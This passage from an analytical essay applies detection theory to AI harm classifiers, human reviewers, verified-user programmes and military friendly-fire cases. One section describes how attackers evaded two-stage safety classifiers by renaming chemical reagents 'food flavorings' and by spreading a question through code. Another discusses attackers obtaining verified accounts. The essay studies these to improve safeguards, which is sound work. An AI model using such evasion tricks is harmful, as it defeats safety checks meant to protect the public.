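A second experiment, which used data from 23 of its 24 participants, delayed the map by ten seconds. Participants still shot more than 90% of enemies, but they shot many more friends. A person walks about 14 metres in ten seconds, so a friend could come into view while the map still showed nobody there. Real tracking systems typically lag by several minutes, according to earlier work that Bryant and Smith cite.

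They concluded that the delay made people readier to fire without reducing their sensitivity. The hit and false-alarm rates support the claim that people became readier to fire, although the text again reverses the sign of c. The claim about sensitivity is doubtful, because if the hit rate stayed the same while the false-alarm rate rose, d′ must have fallen. Individual values of d′ varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed this drop.

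Warning people about the delay made no difference. However, everyone played the unwarned block first, so some may already have noticed the delay before the warning. The warning was also of limited use, since the map still didn't show where a friend was now. The best response was to give a missing dot less weight and rely more on their eyes, which they apparently did not do enough.

Moderators could face the same problem if their screen shows whether an account is trusted but updates only once a day. If the screen also showed the time of the last update, they would at least know when to look for other evidence.

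### How an aid's threshold changes its user

An aid has its own threshold, and moving it changes what its alarms and its silences mean. Researchers use "compliance" for acting when the aid raises an alarm and "reliance" for not acting when it stays silent.

In *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems. The study built on earlier evidence that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, so people respond less readily to the next alarm, while misses mainly reduce reliance, so people check for themselves even when the aid is silent.

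False alarms may also be more noticeable than misses, because an alarm interrupts the user and a miss may pass unnoticed. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested this with 68 people who monitored drones using a collision-avoidance aid. The researchers made the aid's misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Both kinds of error then reduced trust by similar amounts, but the difference in behaviour remained. Compliance was higher with the aid that tended to miss collisions, and reliance was higher with the aid that tended to raise false alarms.

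An ideal user would behave the same way. Suppose a classifier with a d′ of 3 advises a person whose own d′ is 2. The table shows how far the person's criterion should move after a flag and after no flag.

| Classifier's false-alarm rate | LR of a flag | Move towards blocking | LR of no flag | Move towards allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

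Lowering the classifier's threshold makes a flag weaker evidence of harm and the absence of a flag stronger evidence of safety. Someone who then complies less with flags and relies more on their absence may therefore be reacting sensibly. Jackson and colleagues' experiment shows the direction of this change, but not whether its size was right. To find out, researchers would have to measure each person's criterion after alarms and after silences and compare the shifts with the formula.

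Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used a measure of this kind in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Participants used a simulated rifle-mounted aid, and the researchers treated the change in response bias, c, as a sign of how much participants relied on it. This is better than counting how often people agree with an aid, since they may agree only because they saw the same thing. A change in c shows that the aid's message altered how much evidence the person required.

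### Cadets and wrong advice

Military training might reduce automation bias, since it teaches judgment, or make it worse, since it also teaches quick use of equipment. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university.

Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to decide from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They answered, received advice they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right about half the time.

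On the easier trials, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. The study's statistical model estimates that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis seems to include nearly every trial. The cadets received AI advice in about 520 easier trials, and the analysis covers 516. Members of the public received it in about 1,580 such trials, and the analysis covers 1,592. Many people counted as rejecting correct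 advice had therefore probably given the correct answer before they received it.

The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but training may not be the reason for it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Cadets also got 77% of the practice trials right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, since the formula gives little weight to evidence from a person with a d′ near zero. But the difference persisted when the researchers controlled for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

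Everyone in this experiment also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. A reviewer who sees the classifier's flag first could be easier to sway, but the study did not test that order.

### Choosing a threshold for the classifier and the reviewer together

Whatever the threshold, how many harmful requests a classifier and a person catch together depends on how their decisions are combined. They catch at least as many as the classifier alone if either can stop a request, but no more than the classifier alone if a person must confirm each flag before a request is stopped.

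In Anthropic's test of approval requests, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers stopped 13.6%. If their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 90.5% of the commands if either could stop one, but only 12% if both had to agree. The 12% figure is too low for a real system, because a flag would presumably make people more suspicious than a routine request does, but it still shows why requiring a person to agree can weaken a safeguard.

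When reviewers must confirm a classifier's flags, lowering its threshold can reduce the amount of harm the classifier and reviewers catch together. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 requests are harmful and the classifier has a d′ of 3. Reviewers see the flagged requests but not their scores. The reviewers have a d′ of 2, their mistakes are independent of the classifier's, and they set their criterion to make as few mistakes as possible.

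| Classifier's false-alarm rate | Classifier's hit rate | Flags to review | Precision of flags | Harmful flags confirmed | Pair's hit rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 563 | 82% | 96% | 45% | 41 |
| 1% | 75% | 1,740 | 43% | 81% | 60% | 126 |
| 10% | 96% | 10,857 | 9% | 43% | 41% | 149 |

Between the last two rows, the classifier's hit rate rises from 75% to 96%, but the hit rate of the classifier and reviewers together falls from 60% to 41%, and together they block slightly more harmless requests. Testing only the classifier could make this look like an improvement. The reviewers become much harder to convince because most of what they see is now harmless. The highest threshold also does badly, because the classifier sends reviewers less than half of the harmful requests, although they confirm nearly all of the ones it sends.

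The reviewers in this example are minimizing total mistakes, which is the wrong goal if a missed harm is worse than a mistaken block. If they instead treated a missed harm as ten times as bad as a mistaken block, lowering the classifier's threshold so that its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 10% would raise the pair's hit rate from 73% to 80%. It would also raise the number of harmless requests blocked from about 500 to about 1,530 and require six times as much reviewing. So the company needs to know what standard its reviewers apply before it can decide whether to lower the threshold.

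Real reviewers may not adjust as neatly as these do. The experiments on rare targets suggest that reviewers will become stricter with feedback, but give less reason to expect this without it. A longer queue could also leave them less time for each case, which would lower their d′ as well as shift their criterion. Their judgments will also usually overlap with the classifier's because they read the same text. Harmless requests that score high are likely to look harmful to a person, so reviewers may be worse at judging flagged requests than a test on ordinary traffic would suggest.

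No study in this section measured how people review flags from an AI harm classifier, so applying the findings to that task is an inference from results on soldiers, students and drone operators. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines users, technical design and organizations as sources of automation bias. That fits the example, in which the same reviewers perform very differently depending on where engineers set the threshold.

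A company can directly test how well the classifier and its reviewers work together. It could run the classifier at two or three thresholds, add requests with known labels to the incoming traffic, and count how many of the harmful ones end up blocked. These requests must be rare enough not to noticeably change the share of harmful requests in the review queue. If engineers put them straight into the queue instead, the test would leave out harmful requests that the classifier doesn't flag.

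### Whether a score or a stated reliability helps

A bare flag leaves out information that a reviewer could use. In the example above, with the classifier's false-alarm rate at 1%, a flagged request has a 43% chance of being harmful on average. A request at the threshold has an 11% chance, and one that scores a standard deviation higher has a 71% chance. Reviewers who see only the flag have to treat both alike.

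If reviewers could see the score and combined it perfectly with their own judgment, the reviewer and classifier together would have a d′ of 3.6, the square root of 3² + 2². If reviewers minimized total mistakes, the pair would catch about 70% of harmful requests and block about 104 harmless ones. This holds even at the low classifier threshold, where the pair caught only 41% without scores. The additional flags would no longer reduce accuracy, because reviewers could see that they are weak, but they would still take time to review.

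People don't combine evidence perfectly, but several experiments suggest that information about an aid's reliability helps them. In Wang and colleagues' study, people who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Wang's co-author Justin Hollands, of Canada's defence research agency, described related work on automated target detection. People who knew whether the system tended towards false alarms or misses were more likely to identify targets in line with that tendency. They also detected targets much better with the system than without it, whichever error it tended towards.

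How an aid's reliability is displayed affects how well people use the aid. In the third of three experiments Bryant summarizes on trust in combat identification aids, people distinguished targets better when a graphic that visibly degraded showed how reliable the aid was. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability appeared in the main display rather than separately. A moderator would probably make better use of a probability beside each flagged conversation than of an accuracy figure in a training manual.

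Other experiments on showing an aid's confidence have found no such benefit. A statement about reliability also helps only if it is true. Kahn and colleagues told participants that some advisers had "undergone extensive testing" and that others were still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the first kind and 4.6% with the second, while members of the public hardly distinguished between them. The researchers interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. It was reasonable given what the cadets had been told, but both kinds of adviser were right only about half the time. A reviewer who trusts a classifier's score can be misled in the same way if the score comes from a test set where half the requests were harmful.

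Developers should therefore correct scores for the real base rate before showing them, and tell reviewers they have done so. Reviewers who aren't told may count the rarity of harm twice, as labellers can. For a request at the threshold, a reviewer who treated the corrected score of 11% as the strength of the evidence, and then adjusted for a base rate of 1%, would put the chance of harm at about 0.1%.

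## What a missing friend signal means

The aid on Kogler's rifle range could signal "friend" or "unknown", but not "enemy". Every IFF system has the same limit. A valid reply to its coded query is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy should not have the code. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a neutral such as an airliner without the military code, or a friend whose equipment is broken or switched off.

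AI companies now face the same problem with their users. They verify some people as security or biology professionals, and everyone else remains unknown.

### How much silence is worth

If friends reply with probability r and enemies never reply, the chance of silence is 1 for an enemy and 1 − r for a friend. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore

1/(1 − r)

The table applies this to a target that had a 20% chance of being hostile before the query.

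| Share of friends that reply (r) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that a silent target is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 96% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% |

Small losses of reliability matter most when the equipment is nearly perfect. If r falls from 0.99 to 0.95, friends are five times as likely to be silent, so the evidence from silence is only a fifth as strong.

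When enemies are rare, even strong evidence may not be enough to conclude that a target is probably hostile. At the Patriot crews' odds of about 4,600 to 1 against a target being hostile, a silent target would have had only about a 0.4% chance of being an enemy if r were 0.95. r would have had to exceed about 0.9998 for silence alone to make a target more likely hostile than friendly. A silent target was much more likely to be a friend with faulty IFF, as investigators suspected of the Tornado.

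Neutral aircraft weaken the evidence further because they never reply to the military code. If a fifth of the harmless aircraft are airliners and the rest are friends with an r of 0.95, 24% of harmless aircraft are silent. The likelihood ratio of silence is then about 4, and even perfect IFF on every friendly aircraft could not raise it above 5.

Repeating the query helps only if the first failure was temporary. Suppose 4% of friends have broken equipment and another 1% miss any given query by chance. One silence gives a likelihood ratio of 20, and two give about 25. Further queries add almost nothing because the friends who are still silent have broken equipment and will never reply.

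The faults discussed so far are in the target's equipment. If the equipment that sends the query or displays the reply is faulty, the friend signal disappears for every friendly target at once.

### The USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 jets from its own carrier group in the Red Sea, destroying one and nearly hitting the other. The US Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later.

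The cruiser commanded the group's air defences, but its IFF was unreliable. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown. Five more failures and resets followed in the last five hours. The crew did not report them to the group's commanders, whose standing orders called for fully working IFF. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. UTC that evening.

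The carrier's jets had attacked Houthi positions in Yemen that night. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. Several aircraft were still flying late in the evening, but observers on the Gettysburg believed all the aircraft had landed.

While the jets were returning, a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew track and engage targets. The new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the friendly jets looked like unknown contacts.

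At 23:23 UTC, the cruiser detected two incoming jets, which its crew took for anti-ship cruise missiles. Both jets were preparing to land and had switched off their electronic-warfare equipment. About a minute later, the ship announced over the radio that it was engaging, and fired at the first jet in self-defence. It fired at the second about 40 seconds later.

The first crew saw the launch and thought the missile was meant for a Houthi weapon. They ejected when it turned towards them, and rescuers recovered both aviators from the sea. The second crew accelerated away. Their pilot said a missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

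Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire, according to the investigation.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members challenging a colleague's mistake. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too heavily on the ship's technology.

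### Acting on a reliability that no longer holds

The investigation described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. In an invented example, an incoming track has a 20% chance of being hostile before it is interrogated, and the crew thinks r is 0.95. If the track is silent, the formula gives the crew an 83% chance that it is hostile. If IFF is not working at all, the chance is still 20%, but the crew sees the same thing on the screen.

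A crew that suspected an IFF fault could allow for it. If they thought there was a one-in-ten chance that IFF was down, the likelihood ratio of silence would fall from 20 to about 7. This adjustment matters even more when two targets are silent. If r is 0.95 and failures are independent, two silences have a combined ratio of 400. A one-in-ten chance of a common fault reduces that to about 10, because a single fault would silence both targets.

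The crew's starting assumption was also wrong. If they believed every friendly jet had landed, they would have expected any incoming track to be hostile before they looked for an IFF reply. The missing reply would then have seemed to confirm this. Both errors made an attack look more likely, and better IFF maintenance would have corrected only one.

The arithmetic alone does not prove that firing was wrong. A jet carries two people, and a cruise missile could kill many of a cruiser's crew. If failing to fire at a missile were ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, minimizing expected harm would justify firing at anything with more than a 9% chance of being hostile.

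The Navy based its criticism of the captain on the other evidence he had. Investigators judged his decision wrong given "the totality of information available", and said people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. For example, the lead jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.

Silence was also ambiguous within the group's command arrangements. Under what Shukla calls "command by negation", subordinates may act unless a superior overrules them. A ship that announces an engagement and hears no objection can take this as approval, but the superior may not have heard the announcement or understood what the target was. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), investigators found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Shukla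 argues that this arrangement suits a force whose systems all work, and that the known faults called for tighter control.

The IFF problem affected other ships too. A Navy officer told reporters that it "was not just a cruiser issue". The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the Aegis combat system these ships use. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

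### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Much less is known about the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the U.S. command for the Middle East, Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement said the cause was under investigation and did not mention IFF. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also counts the three losses as friendly fire.

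*Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources attributed all three losses to one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a claim nobody has corroborated. It also describes an interview on Iranian state television in which three men said that they had flown two F-5 jets into Kuwait at very low altitude and bombed an American base, and that the resulting confusion led a Kuwaiti fighter to shoot down the F-15Es. The men hid their faces and had an obvious interest in taking credit.

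If a single pilot shot down all three jets, the losses may all stem from one misidentification. If Iranian jets were over Kuwait, an unknown aircraft there was more likely to be hostile than one over Iraq in 2003. Even if both are true, it is still unclear whether the F-15Es sent a friend signal or whether the Kuwaitis could read one. Allies can use encrypted IFF together only if they have compatible equipment and codes, so the same jet can have a high r for an American battery and an r of zero for an allied battery that lacks them.

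The F-16 that another American aircraft shot down on 4 December 2026 was also flying near recent attacks. Xinhua quotes CENTCOM as saying the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces. The full investigation is still under way.

All three incidents are consistent with the experiments in which people who expected enemies shot more friends. But nearly any friendly-fire case would be, because air defence crews seldom fire unless they expect an attack.

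### Verified users of AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that let verified security professionals do work their models might otherwise refuse. The first tier of OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is called Daybreak Blue and reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. The second, Daybreak Red, covers more advanced work, including authorized security assessments, and gives access to models built for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue and refuses less only under Red. This fits the cost formula, since a missed harm is likely to be worse when the model is more capable.

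Anyone can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code or patch known flaws, but classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an attack works. The company's Cyber Verification Program offers "reduced blocking classifiers". The programme now has three tiers. According to Anthropic, organizations that use its API or Enterprise plan can apply for any of them, while customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans are eligible for one, Defense Access.

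Biology has similar schemes. Vetted organizations can use OpenAI's general models for legitimate life-science work under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a more specialized model available to approved users at eligible organizations.

Verification works like an IFF reply. If 5% of legitimate users are verified and attackers never are, a lack of verification has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which is very weak evidence that a user is an attacker.

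In reality, a few attackers will get verified. If a share q of attackers and a share v of legitimate users are verified, the two likelihood ratios are

verified: q/v

not verified: (1 − q)/(1 − v)

If q is 0.1% and v is 5%, a verified user's odds of being an attacker are a fiftieth of the starting odds. The next table applies this to the worked example from the section on costs, in which 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a missed harm is as bad as 10,000 false refusals, and the classifier has a d′ of 3. It assumes that verified and unverified people send requests at the same rate.

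| User | Likelihood ratio | β* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if there is no programme | 1 | 1 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Verified | 0.02 | 50 | 58% | 0.25% |
| Not verified | 1.05 | 0.95 | 93.5% | 6.9% |

Verified users benefit a great deal, and the threshold for everyone else hardly changes. The classifier catches a smaller share of harmful requests from verified users, but this is acceptable because so few of their requests are harmful.

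Security professionals would gain even more if their harmless requests scored higher than other people's. If their average score were one standard deviation higher, the system would refuse 31% of these requests at the general threshold and 3.6% at the verified threshold.

A company might still want a stricter threshold for unverified users once professionals have another route. The likelihood ratio cannot justify this at 5% enrolment, but a reduction in the harm done by refusals might. Refusing unverified users does less damage if the people who most need answers about malware have all been verified, but this argument fails if many professionals remain outside the programme. An earlier version of Anthropic's page describes some dual-use security work as blocked by default, with defenders able to apply for an exemption. While few defenders are enrolled, that default needs almost the same justification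 as it would without the programme.

Lack of verification would mean more where nearly every legitimate user was verified. If 95% of the people with good reason to test a particular kind of attack were verified, the ratio would rise to about 20. The relevant figure is therefore the percentage verified among legitimate users who make that kind of request, not among all customers.

### Who cannot send the signal

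An average r can hide people who have no way of being verified. According to OpenAI, individuals applying for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a compatible physical security key. They cannot normally apply for Red. OpenAI also says the programme is not available in every region. A legitimate researcher in an excluded region has an r of zero, like an airliner that does not carry the military code, so their lack of verification is not evidence about them either way.

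Informal barriers may matter too. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher one morning and that the company approved the researcher's application within about three hours. It suggests that early approvals favoured people with published work, conference talks or an established firm. This is one newsletter's impression, but such a pattern would leave out students and newcomers, who have had less time to build a public record.

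Unverified people can have ordinary needs. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, recounts being blocked when he asked Claude Code about new settings for Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. We can't tell from one anecdote how often this happens, but a company could measure it by comparing false-refusal rates for verified and unverified people who do the same work.

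Some verified users will also look unverified. Approval for Daybreak alone does not reduce refusals, because administrators must enable access and users may have to switch it on for each request. In OpenAI's coding app, the switch is off by default. A professional who forgets to turn it on is like a pilot who has not turned on the IFF transponder. For a classifier, r is the share of legitimate requests that arrive with the signal, which may be much lower than the share of users who have been approved.

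### Stolen and borrowed credentials

A friend signal loses its value if enemies can send it, and attackers are so rare that a few stolen accounts can be enough to make the signal useless. Suppose a million people use a model, 100 of them are attackers, and about 50,000 of the legitimate users are verified. If five attackers obtain verified accounts, then 5% of attackers and about 5% of legitimate users are verified, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and verification provides essentially no evidence about whether a user is an attacker.

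Attackers also have more reason to seek verification when it gives them a higher threshold. A company that measured q before it reduced refusals could therefore find it much higher afterwards. The attackers who get verified may also be the most capable ones, which would make missed harms more severe as well as more common.

OpenAI's requirements address part of this problem. The physical key holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Users can lose access if they turn off the required security settings. For GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model, requests must come from approved network addresses. OpenAI also forbids members to pass access on to their own customers, because those customers' requests would then carry the member's friend signal.

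None of these measures can stop verified people from misusing their own accounts. Similarly, an IFF reply shows that an aircraft has the right equipment and code, but not what its pilot intends. According to Anthropic's earlier page, members had to let the company retain their data, which would at least allow it to investigate a suspected attack. A company should also keep some limit for verified users, because their lower chance of causing harm justifies raising the threshold but not removing it.

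The verification process can also fail. OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue users that it had fixed an unspecified technical issue in the process and removed their access, and it asked them to reapply. Such a fault could admit people who don't qualify, which raises q, or reject people who do, which lowers v. Either error would make the company's likelihood ratios wrong until someone noticed.

### Finding a silent fault in a classifier

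Like the cruiser's IFF, a harm classifier can fail without obvious signs. If it crashes and the system lets unscored answers through, users see the same answers they would have seen if it had found nothing harmful. The checks below are inferred from the naval case and ordinary statistics, and do not describe any company's practice.

A missing flag is normally some evidence against harm. If the classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a missing flag has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, so it cuts the odds of harm to about a tenth of what they were. If there is also a 10% chance that the classifier is down, the ratio rises to about 0.19, and a missing flag cuts the odds only to about a fifth. Software should therefore record "scored and not flagged" separately from "not scored".

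The simplest check is to send known harmful requests through the system at regular intervals. If the classifier normally catches 90% of them, a healthy system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing three in a row, so three straight misses are good reason to suspect a complete failure. Partial failures take longer to find. Suppose engineers raise an alarm when the classifier misses at least six of 25 test requests. About 3% of batches would set off a false alarm while the classifier was still catching 90%, and about 81% would set off the alarm if that rate fell to 70%.

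Engineers should send the test requests through the same entry point as users' requests. If they send them straight to the classifier, they will not notice that the connection to it has broken. They should also include requests known to be harmless, to detect a fault that makes the system refuse too much. They should replace old test cases before developers tune the classifier to them.

A warship can run a similar test with any aircraft whose identity is certain. The Gettysburg's own helicopter was approaching its deck when the ship launched the first missile. If a crew thought there was a 10% chance that IFF was down, and a known friend with an r of 0.95 failed to reply, that chance would rise to 69%. A reply would have been less informative on the Gettysburg, because its IFF faults were intermittent.

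Engineers can also track the distribution of scores over time. A sudden change in the scores of ordinary traffic, when neither the users nor the product has changed, suggests a fault in the classifier or in the text reaching it. Cunningham and colleagues' rate implies 500 flags per million exchanges. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 22, so a fall to 400 would stand out, although real traffic also varies with weekends and news.

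Tracking scores cannot replace test requests, because harmful requests are too rare to affect the totals much. If 90 of 500 flags were correct and a fault reduced the correct flags to 70, the total would fall only to 480, which looks like ordinary variation.

Overall rates can also hide a fault that affects a small group. In the example of verified users, suppose the service that checks membership fails and the system treats everyone as unverified. The overall false-refusal rate rises only from 6.6% to 6.9%, but for verified users it rises from 0.25% to 6.9%. Companies should therefore track scores and refusals separately for each user tier, language and product.

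The third check compares the number of requests entering each layer with the number of scores coming out. If a layer receives a million requests and returns 990,000 scores, it has failed to score 10,000 requests. An automatic alert can report this within seconds and needs no labelled cases. The check cannot detect a layer that still returns scores that have become meaningless, for example because it receives only the first line of every request.

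Alerts are useful only if they reach the people who act on the classifier's output. The Gettysburg's IFF faults were in a logbook, but the operators who took over that night did not know about them. The screen where reviewers judge conversations should show a warning when a layer is down, and the warning should stay there until someone repairs the layer, so that the next shift sees it too. Alerts can also sound too often. A crew that resets the same equipment eleven times a day may stop paying attention to each failure, so engineers should count repeated short failures and report them as one serious fault.

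Once engineers find a fault, they need to decide how the remaining layers should work until it is repaired. Suppose a first classifier normally stops 90% of harmful requests and very few harmless ones. If it fails, the odds that a request reaching the second classifier is harmful become ten times as high, so the second classifier's β* should fall to a tenth of its usual value. If the second classifier has a d′ of 3 and a usual β* of 1, its false-alarm rate would rise from 6.7% to 23%. Engineers can calculate and test this emergency threshold in advance.

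## A third answer between blocking and allowing

A system can use two thresholds, allowing requests that score below the lower one, blocking those that score above the upper one, and examining the rest before deciding. An air-defence crew does something similar when it classes a contact as unknown, challenges it by IFF or radio, and holds fire while it waits for a reply. In the earlier table of equivalents, holding fire corresponded to allowing a request, but here it is temporary and closer to withholding an answer until someone has checked it.

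### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review always gives the right answer and costs C_R in staff time, computing or delay. As before, P is the probability that the request is harmful, given the evidence. Allowing the request costs P × C_MH on average and blocking it costs (1 − P) × C_FR, so the system should

allow if P × C_MH < C_R

block if (1 − P) × C_FR < C_R

and review everything else. The two thresholds on P are therefore C_R/C_MH and 1 − C_R/C_FR. There is a gap between them only if

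C_R < (C_FR × C_MH)/(C_FR + C_MH)

The right-hand side is the average cost of deciding a case exactly on the single threshold, where blocking and allowing are equally bad. A review helps most there, so if it isn't worthwhile for that case, it isn't worthwhile for any other. When a missed harm is far worse than a false refusal, the right-hand side is almost equal to C_FR, so a review has to cost less than one false refusal to be worthwhile.

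In the worked example from the section on costs, 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a missed harm is as bad as 10,000 false refusals, and the classifier has a d′ of 3. If a review is a tenth as bad as a false refusal, the system should allow requests with less than a 0.001% chance of being harmful, block those with more than a 90% chance, and review the rest.

| Cost of a review, in false refusals | Reviews per million requests | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Total cost, in false refusals |
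|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 66,800 | 7 | 134,000 |
| 0.5 | 102,000 | 2 | 4 | 93,000 |
| 0.1 | 232,000 | 0 | 1 | 35,000 |

Cheap, perfect review would cut the total cost by about three-quarters. The system would almost never block a request without reviewing it first, because harm is so rare that hardly any request reaches a 90% chance of being harmful. The classifier would mainly select requests for review.

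### Reviewers who make mistakes or run out of time

If reviewers are wrong with probability e, whichever kind of case they see, a review costs

C_R + e × [P × C_MH + (1 − P) × C_FR]

Even a small e matters when a reviewer can do great damage by wrongly approving a harmful request. In the example, an e of 1% lowers the upper threshold from 90% to 0.9% and raises the total cost from 35,000 to 43,000, which is still far below the cost without review.

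*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to days when a river becomes too warm for salmon. It assumes that a missed warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. Under the formulas, a day should be reviewed when the probability that it is too warm is between 1% and 67%. On 1,208 test days, a rule based on the classifier's confidence sent 31% of days to a perfect reviewer, and the average daily cost was equal to 0.42 reviews. The average was 0.60 for an automatic threshold adjusted for the costs, and it would have been 1 if every day had been reviewed.

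A more complex estimator ranked the classifier's errors slightly better but had a higher loss (0.57). It had to identify risks of about 1% from only 1,195 days of training data. A harm classifier with a lower threshold of 0.001% would need far more data to place that threshold reliably.

Sending cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the classifier on those cases. In the river study, reviewers needed to be right 93% of the time to break even. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Real reviewers are unlikely to be equally accurate on every case, as these were, so a company should measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases they will receive.

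Yu and colleagues show that when there are too few reviewers, the reviewers should take the cases where review reduces expected loss the most. This reduction is the expected loss from the better automatic decision minus the loss from review. In the worked example with perfect reviewers, checking a request exactly at the single threshold saves 0.9 times the loss from a false refusal. On the same scale, checking a request with half that probability of harm saves 0.4, while checking one with a 10% chance of harm, a thousand times the threshold, still saves 0.8. Reviewers with little time should therefore mostly check requests that the system would otherwise refuse, since nearly all of those are harmless.

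### Two classifiers in a row

The reviewer can be another model. In Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, the request and answer classifiers both ran on all traffic, and either could stop the exchange without review by another model. Together they increased the computation required by 23.7%.

Attackers found ways to exploit the separation. They had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless on its own, or they scattered the parts of a question through a piece of code. These tricks also made the model less capable. On a hard science exam, one cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

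In the successor that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe scored every exchange from the main model's activations and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that read the request and answer together. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, and refused if the result was too high.

On average, such a system uses the compute needed for screening plus the compute needed for the second classifier multiplied by the share of traffic escalated to it. In an earlier version, the screening model used about a third as much compute as the second classifier, which received 10% of traffic, so the total was about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The final version screens with a probe, which uses almost no compute, so its total is only about 5.5%, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic puts the added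 compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small model, then larger classifier | 28 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

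Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original design, but the second stage can't explain most of that drop. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the original design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the single exchange classifier refused less traffic than the final system. The two-stage design clearly needs much less computing power. It may also be harder to break, but attackers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 queries, so its lower rate of serious weaknesses could easily be due to chance.

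### What agreement between classifiers is worth

Suppose a system blocks only when two classifiers agree. If their errors are independent, both rates multiply:

joint hit rate = H₁ × H₂

joint false-alarm rate = F₁ × F₂

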